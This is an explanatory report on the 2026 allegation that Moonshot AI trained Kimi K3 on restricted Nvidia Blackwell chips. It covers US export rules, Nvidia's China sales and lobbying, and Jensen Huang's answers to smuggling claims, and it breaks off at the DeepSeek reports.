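# Nvidia's chief executive and the White House claim about Kimi K3's Blackwell chips

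## The companies, the chips and the export rules

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of obtaining and using Blackwell chips that Chinese companies may not buy without an American licence. Blackwell is a generation of AI processors from Nvidia, the world's leading AI chipmaker. News reports soon presented Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, as opposing Kratsios, but they were based on an interview Huang had given the day before the accusation.

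Moonshot is a Beijing company that develops the Kimi language models. It released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot ranked the model behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall capability. The model was also cheap, and Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* linked its release to a sell-off in Nvidia and other chip stocks, as investors wondered whether AI would need so much hardware.

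Whether anyone broke the law depends on rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The restrictions on a chip depend on how powerful it is, where it goes and who owns the company that receives it. In July 2026, the rules for buying a chip were very different from the rules for renting one.

### Training, distillation and open weights

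A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by training. The developer feeds in text, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. This cycle repeats over an enormous body of data. It requires chips that do arithmetic quickly and move weights and intermediate results in and out of memory fast enough to keep up. A common Blackwell server holds eight processors, so a large training run has to connect many servers and synchronize their work.

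Running a finished model, or inference, takes less computing power than training it, but K3 still needs a lot. Moonshot recommends at least 64 of Nvidia's H20 chips, a weaker model made for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. So a Chinese company can serve its customers on older chips and still badly want Blackwells to train its next model.

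Distillation means training one model to imitate another's answers to a large number of questions, which is cheaper than reaching the same ability from raw data. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had done this covertly and on a large scale to Anthropic's Fable, though he accepted that distillation also has legitimate uses. The chip rules don't apply to distillation. That dispute concerns the American labs' terms of service and intellectual property, the ground on which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Huang told Axios that learning from other AI is "fundamental to intelligence", but agreed that companies should answer for breaking contracts. The distillation and chip allegations can be true or false independently, since a company that distils a rival's model still needs chips to train its own.

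K3 is also an open-weight model. Moonshot published the trained parameters later in July, so anyone can download, run and alter them. American sanctions could keep investors away from Moonshot, as The Next Web pointed out, but they would not take the model out of circulation. Outsiders ordinarily cannot tell from a file of weights which chips were used to train a model, so they could not settle that question by inspecting K3.

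### Four Nvidia products and two limits

BIS sorts chips by two measurements. Total processing performance combines the number of operations a chip performs each second with the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case review of an export to China only if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. For anything stronger, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means the exporter may apply but should expect a refusal.

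| Product | What it is | Computing speed (limit: 21,000) | Memory speed (limit: 6,500 GB/s) | Export to China, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Older chip, weakened to meet US limits for China | Below | Below | Licence considered case by case |
| H200 | Older but stronger chip | Below | Below | Licence considered case by case |
| B300 | Blackwell processor sold in ordinary servers | Above | Above | Licence presumed denied |
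| GB300 | Blackwell processors joined to an Nvidia central processor | Above | Above | Licence presumed denied |

Nvidia packages the processors differently in the B300 and the GB300. The difference matters little legally, but it matters more when comparing reports about Moonshot's hardware, because Kratsios named the GB300.

Even the H200, which Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell in China, can be exported there only under certain conditions. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the goods. The Chinese buyer must screen its remote users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of any of those users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

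### Buying or importing a Blackwell chip

The simplest way for Moonshot to get a Blackwell chip would be to have one shipped to China under a licence. The regulations in July 2026 allowed for such licences, but the presumption of denial made them close to impossible to get. Press reports that call the chips "banned" simplify this. Kratsios described Moonshot's conduct as a breach of export rules, which implies that no licence existed.

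Diversion starts with a sale that looks permissible. A company in a country where Nvidia's customers may receive Blackwells buys the servers, and then it or a middleman sends them on to China. American law applies to each of these steps. BIS requires a licence for a re-export from one foreign country to another, and for an in-country transfer, meaning a change of user or use within a single country. Without that licence, the import was illegal in July 2026, even if the first sale had been lawful. Sellers and middlemen have duties too. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reminds them that nobody may proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid finding out. Tom's Hardware noted that China's own policies also block Blackwell imports, though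 Beijing had apparently not cracked down on the AI companies that held them.

### Buying through a subsidiary abroad

On 17 November 2023, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company, wherever located, if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Thailand could therefore no longer buy the chips without a licence, even if it kept them there.

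In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. The rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 of the regulations to section 742.6. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new compliance requirements. The headquarters requirement predated the rule, but for the most powerful chips its text was now among provisions that BIS had said it would not enforce, so exporters could not easily tell whether it still applied.

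BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its short memo, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), confirmed that the bureau still enforced the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the memo also applied to products containing the chips. This matters because customers usually receive Blackwells inside servers.

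A purchase by a Moonshot subsidiary in July 2026 therefore needed a licence, which the January rule presumed BIS would refuse. The legal status of purchases made in the year before the memo is much less settled. In a post quoted in Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*, Chris McGuire, a State Department official under Biden, argued that Chinese companies had very likely been buying "at scale" through their foreign arms and that "all of this was legal". A BIS spokesperson replied that the requirements had "been in place since 2023" (Quartz, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) relayed a claim that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips had changed hands this way. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, a Reuters report, the subsidiaries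 may have been receiving the chips for almost a year, but the number exported was unclear.

BIS has the better case on the text. It never formally repealed the requirement, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). BIS also wrote in the January 2026 rule, four months before the memo, that it was maintaining the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. McGuire's point is stronger as a description of what exporters could reasonably have believed. Greenberg Traurig also warned of inadvertent violations caused by confusion across the industry.

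The memo also allowed genuine data centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations to keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". Whether a Chinese-owned data centre in Southeast Asia could keep using its chips might therefore depend partly on when it bought them.

### Renting the chips

Moonshot could use Blackwell chips remotely without buying them. For example, a data centre company with no Chinese parent could buy Blackwell servers and install them in Thailand. Moonshot's engineers in Beijing could then rent the servers, upload their data and code, run the training job and download the finished weights. The servers would stay in Thailand, and the data centre company would still own them.

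Remote access to the chips was generally lawful in July 2026. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's powers, covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers but does not explicitly mention remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Kratsios alleged both that Moonshot had acquired servers and that it had accessed chips in Thailand. Renting the Thai machines was probably legal if an independent operator owned them, but the headquarters requirement applied if a Moonshot subsidiary had bought them.

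BIS made one important exception in its policy statement of May 2025, warning that a licence might be necessary where a party knew that a model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A supplier who knew this could need a licence to ship chips to a data centre that would train models for a Chinese company, and an American who knew it could need one just to help with the training. A commercial model such as K3 does not obviously meet that test, and BIS would have had to show what the supplier knew. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that may receive American technology only under licence. It reserved the right to add foreign companies "even where no violation of the EAR [the export regulations] occurs", so a company could be listed over a lawful rental.

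FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, put the position more starkly, saying that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign adversaries trained models on rented chips. That is roughly right about the rental but overstated, because BIS could always attach conditions to the delivery of the chips, as it did in January when it made H200 buyers screen their remote users. In November 2026 it extended its controls on deliveries much further, requiring licences for chips bound for overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for most shipments to Thailand and four other countries.

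### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on a more direct remedy, the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add remote access to the 2018 statute alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item from another location "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service". The definition covers only use that the Commerce Secretary determines could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would cover deliberate, reckless and negligent access, but criminal liability would still require the same state of mind as before.

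The bill would give the government the power to regulate rentals and to penalise anyone who provides access in breach of the rules, but it would not itself ban any rentals. Commerce would have to keep the relevant committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's legislative tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version the month before, and both texts went to the Senate Banking Committee. A narrower proposal, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quoted the act's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, as complaining of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy".

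The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by early December 2026, but its central idea could pass sooner as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to it. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and includes language backed by McCormick on remote access to data centres abroad, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the package.

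## Nvidia's business and lobbying over China, 2022 to 2026

By the time Congress took up those bills, China had become a small part of Nvidia's business. Customers in China and Hong Kong provided 19% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 and 9% in the year after. Total revenue still grew 65% in that second year because American customers nearly doubled their spending. Huang kept lobbying to sell in China because he expected the market there to become very large. In August 2025 he told analysts that it could have been worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year.

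### China in Nvidia's accounts

The annual figures below come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces part of Nvidia's annual report. The quarterly figures come from Nvidia's report for the three months to 26 July 2026, either directly or by subtracting one quarter from a half-year total.

| Period | China and Hong Kong | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3bn | $60.9bn | 20% |
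| Year to January 2025 | $25.0bn | $130.5bn | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7bn | $215.9bn | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.7bn | $44.1bn | 22% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $4.0bn | $46.7bn | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6bn | $81.6bn | 6% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $7.9bn | $96.2bn | 8% |

Nvidia's revenue from China fell 59% between the quarter ending in April 2025 and the quarter ending in July 2025, after a US order stopped sales of its H20 chip.

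These figures count a sale as Chinese if Nvidia's direct customer has its headquarters in China or Hong Kong. Until late 2025, Nvidia sorted revenue by billing location instead. On that older basis, Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* gives $5.8 billion for the year to January 2023, when the first controls arrived, or about 21% of Nvidia's $27 billion total revenue. (Bullfincher's own percentage is higher, apparently because its total leaves out smaller markets.) For the year to January 2025, the older method gives $17.1 billion, against $25.0 billion by headquarters, so companies based in China must have bought at least $7.9 billion of Nvidia products that year on invoices sent elsewhere.

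The change of method also removed Singapore from the accounts. *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Nvidia had attributed $10.2 billion, 22% of its revenue, to customers billed there in the quarter to July 2025. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and almost always had the goods shipped elsewhere, and that more than 99% of its revenue there from restricted data-centre chips came from orders for American customers. Neither method shows where a chip ends up. If a Singaporean company bought servers and sent them on to Shanghai, Nvidia would not count the sale as Chinese under the current method.

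The $7.9 billion for the quarter to July 2026 is hard to explain as chips going to China. Nvidia reported that shipments to China of its Hopper data-centre chips, which include the H20 and H200, made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. That leaves about $7 billion. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from products outside the data centre, such as PCs and workstations, was $7.2 billion, and Chinese customers can't have provided nearly all of it. A good part of the money was therefore probably for data-centre equipment that the buyers installed abroad or built into servers for someone else. Some may have been for networking gear. Nvidia gives no breakdown, and the figure is not evidence that any sale was illegal.

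In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion. Colette Kress, who was running the company after Huang's resignation in November, told analysts it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, or 2% of the total. She said Nvidia had stopped shipping them but did not say why or for how long, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus 3%, and assumed none from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

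### The first controls and the H20

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its two best data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100, in China. BIS issued general rules for chips of that class in October. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which fell outside the limits because they exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly. BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by changing what it measured. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less computing speed than the H100 but very fast memory. This made it poor for training models and good for running finished ones.

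On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion because it had built up stock and ordered parts for a product it could no longer sell.

The US government reversed its position in July, when Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences. In August, President Trump confirmed the unusual condition that the government would take 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia reported later that month that the government had not published any regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

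The dispute involved little money. By late October 2025 Nvidia had made only about $50 million from H20s sold under the new licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025), so the government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

Beijing was the main reason. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including a possible hidden way to track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such "backdoor". Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September the regulator reportedly told the largest ones to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have made matters worse in July, when he said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. But Beijing had wanted for years to replace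 foreign chips with its own, so it had reason to discourage purchases even without his remark.

### The H200 deal

On 8 December 2025, weeks after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25%. BIS changed its licensing policy in January.

This time the government collected its share through an import tariff, which the Constitution allows. Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes the H200, so a chip bound for China would not ordinarily pass through the United States. Nvidia reported that its licences required an inspection there before shipment, and that every H200 sold under them therefore incurred a 25% tariff.

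Nvidia also reported that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. Across all its products, it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of making them. If the H200 earned a similar margin and the tariff applied to the full sale price, Nvidia would have kept about 50 cents, which is still very profitable but much less attractive than selling a chip elsewhere.

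Few sales followed at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Washington had licensed a wider group of buyers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*), but Beijing was holding the chips back. Nvidia took a charge of $0.4 billion in the first half of its fiscal year for H200 stock and orders it no longer expected to need.

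Beijing eased its import restrictions slightly in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

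Nvidia has not published how many H200s it has sold to China, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. At a guessed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion in revenue would mean 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Sales in the previous quarter could add at most about 35,000. The total would then be around 100,000, assuming nearly all the licensed Hopper products were H200s.

Reuters, as cited by AsiaOne, reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, which fits the estimate. It also reported that around 600,000 were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That second figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because 600,000 chips at $25,000 each would have brought in $15 billion, several times what Nvidia reported. Nvidia may not have booked most of those sales yet, or the figure may be too high. Either way, far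 fewer H200s had reached the mainland than Washington was willing to allow.

### Huang, Trump and Congress

Huang had unusually good access to Trump. He travelled with the president to Saudi Arabia in May 2025, and that October Trump said Huang was one of the people who had talked him out of sending federal forces to San Francisco. GamesBeat attributed their good relations to Huang's emphasis on bringing high-value technology jobs to the United States. In April 2025 Nvidia had promised to produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the country over four years.

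Huang's access to Trump did not always get him what he wanted. In early April 2025 he attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, and NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. But Nvidia received the licence order the same day. Later that year Huang hoped to sell China a weakened Blackwell chip. Trump talked about allowing the sale, but in November the White House ruled it out for the time being.

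The evidence of Huang's influence is stronger for the two decisions that favored Nvidia. Huang met Trump a few days before the H20 reversal in July 2025, and Trump said he had asked for a 20% share for the government and Huang had negotiated him down to 15%. AsiaOne reports that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. In both cases, Trump was also negotiating with Beijing over trade, including China's restrictions on rare earth metals. Those talks may have mattered as much as Huang's lobbying, and the timing fits either explanation.

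Nvidia's main fight in Congress in 2025 was over the GAIN AI Act, a proposal by the Republican senator Jim Banks. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Exporters would have had to certify that they had no unfilled American orders. In October, the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill.

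Nvidia argued that the bill would restrict competition worldwide and addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers in order to serve others. Huang went to Washington on 3 December, met Trump and Republican senators, and told reporters that the bill would harm the country even more than the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Microsoft supported the bill. As one of Nvidia's largest American customers, it would have been among the first to receive chips, so both companies were arguing for their own commercial interest.

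Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill that December, and Trump approved H200 sales within days of Huang's visit. The January rule still included protections for American customers' orders similar to those Banks had proposed, but BIS can change them without a vote.

### The argument over selling

Huang's case for selling to China is mostly about software. Developers write AI programs using CUDA, a programming platform Nvidia designed for its own chips. A Chinese company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest a lot of code. It then has less reason to return to Nvidia, and its engineers have helped fix faults in Huawei's tools that would have put off the next customer. If Chinese labs then release popular open models that run best on Huawei hardware, buyers in other countries may choose Huawei as well. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to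 China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country".

The best evidence for this comes from the period when Nvidia was largely out of the market. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of advanced AI chips in China had fallen from 95% to zero. James judged that the H200, which arrived the following August, came too late because Chinese chips had taken over.

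But American controls were only part of the reason. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington had agreed to license it, and then did the same with the H200. Huang's argument works best if Chinese companies can choose their own chips and would choose Nvidia's. Since mid-2025 Beijing has made much of that choice for them, and a more generous American policy probably would not have kept them on CUDA for long.

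Opponents of the sales argue that computing power limits what Chinese AI companies can do, so selling them chips strengthens a rival directly. On BIS's measure of total processing performance, the H200 scores about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,400. A company would need six or seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H200, and would lose some performance by connecting more chips. The two chips differ little in memory speed, so the H200's advantage matters most for training.

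Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, made the critics' point in 2024 when he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power even as Beijing restricted the H200. These companies would have little reason to want Nvidia's older chips if domestic ones were already good and plentiful enough.

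The critics have a stronger case about the next few years. More H200s would let Chinese labs train larger models or run more experiments, and that effect does not depend on a forecast about software habits. How much it matters depends on volume, though, and about 100,000 chips is modest by the standards of the largest American data centres. Huang may yet prove right about the longer run. China's chipmakers gained customers and experience while Nvidia was away, and those gains will be hard to reverse.

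### What Nvidia gains and loses

Nvidia's accounts show that it did not need China in 2026. Its revenue doubled in a year when it made few licensed sales there, and its forecast assumed none. Nvidia stood to gain a possible future market, which also gave it a reason to avoid offending Washington or Beijing. Chinese buyers are unlikely to rely on a supplier that Washington may cut off, and Beijing can close the market at any time.

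Chinese AI models can earn Nvidia money even if it sells no chips in China. A company in Brazil or Germany that downloads an open model needs hardware to run it, and will often rent or buy Nvidia's. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it believed demand for open-source models "promotes use of our products worldwide". It also warned that restrictions on its ability to support such models could hurt its business, and that it could lose sales if people ran them mainly on competitors' chips. In September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.9 billion. In *Nvidia postQ*, Kyal (2026) expected the purchase to help Nvidia work with both open and closed models.

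When Huang defended Chinese open models in July 2026, Nvidia considered them good for its sales. Investors had just taken the opposite view in the sell-off that followed Kimi K3's release. Huang may have been sincere despite Nvidia's commercial interest, since he had argued for wide access to AI for years.

Diversion is a more uncomfortable subject, because Nvidia keeps the money even if a middleman later smuggles servers containing its chips into China. It sells mostly to server makers, distributors and cloud companies, and records the revenue when it delivers to them. A smuggler's order looks like any other in the accounts, and checking buyers more closely would take time and perhaps lose Nvidia some sales.

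However, Nvidia probably gains little from any one diverted chip. It reported in August 2026 that it could not get enough supply to meet demand, so a chip that did not go to a smuggler could go to another buyer at about the same price. Demand from smugglers might still support prices or help sell older stock, and supply will not always be short. But Nvidia would not have lost the full value of smuggled chips if smugglers had not bought them.

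The possible losses are much larger. Nvidia warned investors that it could face penalties for breaking export rules "even if the violation occurred without our knowledge". Proof of large-scale smuggling also gives Washington a reason to restrict lawful sales, both in China and in the countries the chips passed through. The November 2026 rules restricted sales to Thailand and four other countries, and Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to report their location. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, acknowledged in November that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's board had just set up a committee to oversee export controls. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) quotes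 a Chinese analyst who thought stricter compliance could lead Nvidia to restrict itself more than the law required and gradually lose its edge.

These risks give Nvidia good reason to prevent diversion, but also reason to hope that nobody proves past diversion, since proof usually leads to tighter rules. Such a company could sincerely want to keep its chips out of China and still be slow to investigate a good customer. Determining whether Nvidia behaved that way would require evidence, beyond its accounts, of what its managers knew about particular buyers and what they did about it. Huang's statement in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion suited the company's interests, but he could also have made it in good faith if he had seen none.

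## How Nvidia answered smuggling allegations before July 2026

Between May 2025 and June 2026, Nvidia and Huang gave four kinds of answer to smuggling allegations, and each would take different evidence to disprove.

| Answer | Where Nvidia gave it | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The story is untrue | Reply to Anthropic, May 2025 | A genuine seizure |
| There is no evidence of diversion | Huang in Taipei, May 2025; reply to a report about DeepSeek, December 2025 | Credible evidence that existed at the time |
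| The hardware is too big to smuggle in useful amounts | Huang in Taipei, May 2025, and in Washington, December 2025 | Large shipments that reached China |
| Smuggled hardware will not work without Nvidia's support | Huang to shareholders, June 2026 | A working data centre built from it |

Huang did not say outright in any of these statements that no restricted chip had ever reached China. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) later described him as having "once professed certainty" about this, and his tone often suggested certainty. He did not accept that some chips had ended up there until December 2026, in testimony to Congress covered in Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026).

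### Baby bumps and lobsters

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the AI Diffusion Rule in *Securing America's compute advantage*, a post published on 30 April 2025, two weeks before the rule was due to take effect. The company called chip smuggling a major threat and said that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics processors alongside live lobsters.

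Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, reported that an Nvidia spokesperson responded to Anthropic's submission by saying American firms should innovate instead of spreading "tall tales" about how smugglers hide bulky, delicate electronics. The spokesperson also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic stood by its submission and pointed to "the well-documented issue of shell companies".

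Both seizures happened. On 25 November 2022, Chinese customs officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau into Zhuhai and found 202 processors and nine smartphones, according to Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022). An officer became suspicious because she said she was five or six months pregnant but looked much further along. Hong Kong Customs (2023) announced that on 28 April, at the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau, its officers searched a car declared as empty and found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards" in the boot.

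But neither case involved AI chips. The woman was carrying Intel processors for ordinary computers. PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* identified the cards beside the lobsters as Nvidia Quadro K2200s, a 2014 model that sold for $160. Combs (2025), in *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*, traced both stories to Anthropic's footnotes and concluded that the parts were far less powerful than AI hardware. People smuggle electronics into China for other reasons, including to avoid import taxes, and nothing in the accounts suggests that American export rules covered these goods.

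Anthropic was wrong to present the two cases as ways around export controls. Nvidia was right that nobody carries a Blackwell system under a coat, but calling the stories "tall tales" suggested that Anthropic had made them up. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) said that Nvidia had denied the incidents ever happened, but Nvidia did not quite say that.

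In its published reply, Nvidia also ignored the more serious allegations. The full submission, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), described Chinese buyers setting up shell companies in third countries and cited a press report of smuggling deals worth more than $100 million each. It also cited a Singapore prosecution over $390 million of servers containing Nvidia chips, which Anthropic said were for DeepSeek. Reuters called this a fraud case in the headline cited in the footnote, so the prosecutors may not have needed to prove where the servers ended up.

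Another of Anthropic's examples is weaker, because the chips involved were almost certainly not AI processors. Anthropic said in its submission that a South Korean company had sent China 53,000 banned American chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each. In the same document, it valued 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s at roughly $40 million, or about $23,500 each.

Both companies had money at stake. Tighter controls would have reduced Nvidia's sales, while Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and needs a steady supply of chips.

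### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

In an interview in Taipei on 17 May 2025, Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, Bloomberg). He said a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would be putting one in a pocket or a backpack. He also said Nvidia's customers monitored themselves carefully because they knew diversion was forbidden and wanted to keep buying.

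Huang had just returned from the Middle East with Trump, who had decided to cancel the AI Diffusion Rule. One purpose of that rule was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. If chips were not being diverted, the rule was less necessary, and Huang welcomed its end in the same interview.

Taken literally, Huang's statement was wrong when he made it. Singapore was already investigating whether shipments of Nvidia chips had broken American restrictions. Anthropic had cited the $390 million case in a submission linked from the post that Nvidia had attacked about two weeks earlier. A prosecution is evidence, though not proof of guilt. A claim that Nvidia itself had found no diversion would have been easier to defend, and may well have been true.

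Nvidia made that narrower claim on another occasion. In May 2026 Culper Research, an investment firm that had bet against Nvidia's shares, quoted the company as having "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". This is better than a lack of evidence because it means somebody looked. How much better depends on who chose the data centres, whether the operators knew inspectors were coming, and whether the inspectors checked each server's serial number.

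Huang's argument that customers police themselves applies only to some buyers. A large cloud company expects to order from Nvidia for many years and would lose a great deal if Nvidia cut it off. A shell company set up to make a few big purchases, the kind of buyer Anthropic had warned about, has no long-term supply to lose.

### Two tons and a football field

Huang spoke about the size of the hardware again on 3 December 2025, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He met Trump and Republican senators the same day, while the industry was pressing for limited chip sales to China, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025).

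In CSIS's transcript *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), Huang described a data-centre GPU that weighs two tons, has one and a half million parts, draws 200,000 watts and costs $3 million. He said people sometimes claimed that such GPUs were being smuggled, and the audience laughed when he added, "I really would love to see it." He said a smuggler would need enough of them to fill a football field before they could run as an AI data centre.

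"GPU" normally means a single processor, but Huang was describing a whole rack, like the Blackwell systems that hold 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A rack is about the worst Nvidia product to try to smuggle, and smugglers don't need one, because manufacturers also sell Blackwells in eight-GPU servers.

A rack's two-ton weight does little to prevent smuggling. Manufacturers ship these systems around the world by ordinary freight, and a smuggler with false papers can use the same aircraft and lorries. The weight rules out hand luggage, the method in the baby-bump story, but nobody would move a large number of servers that way.

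The point about the football field is more serious, because a large training run needs many processors in one place, with enough electricity and cooling. But Chinese AI companies already had data centres, and Huang had told the same audience a little earlier that China had twice as much energy as the United States and built things extraordinarily fast.

In November 2025, the month before Huang spoke, US prosecutors charged four people in a case involving the alleged export of about 400 restricted A100s, according to The National (2025). Those chips would fill about 50 eight-processor servers, which would take up far less space than a football field, but the case was hard to reconcile with the suggestion that nobody could show him any smuggling.

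Five days after the event, the Justice Department announced a crackdown on another smuggling operation, whose goods included H200s. Trump said the same day that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, as the Reuters report *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* noted. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, worried that Trump might now silence his own prosecutors.

### The DeepSeek reports

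On 10 December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. It cited six people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarised how the scheme allegedly worked.

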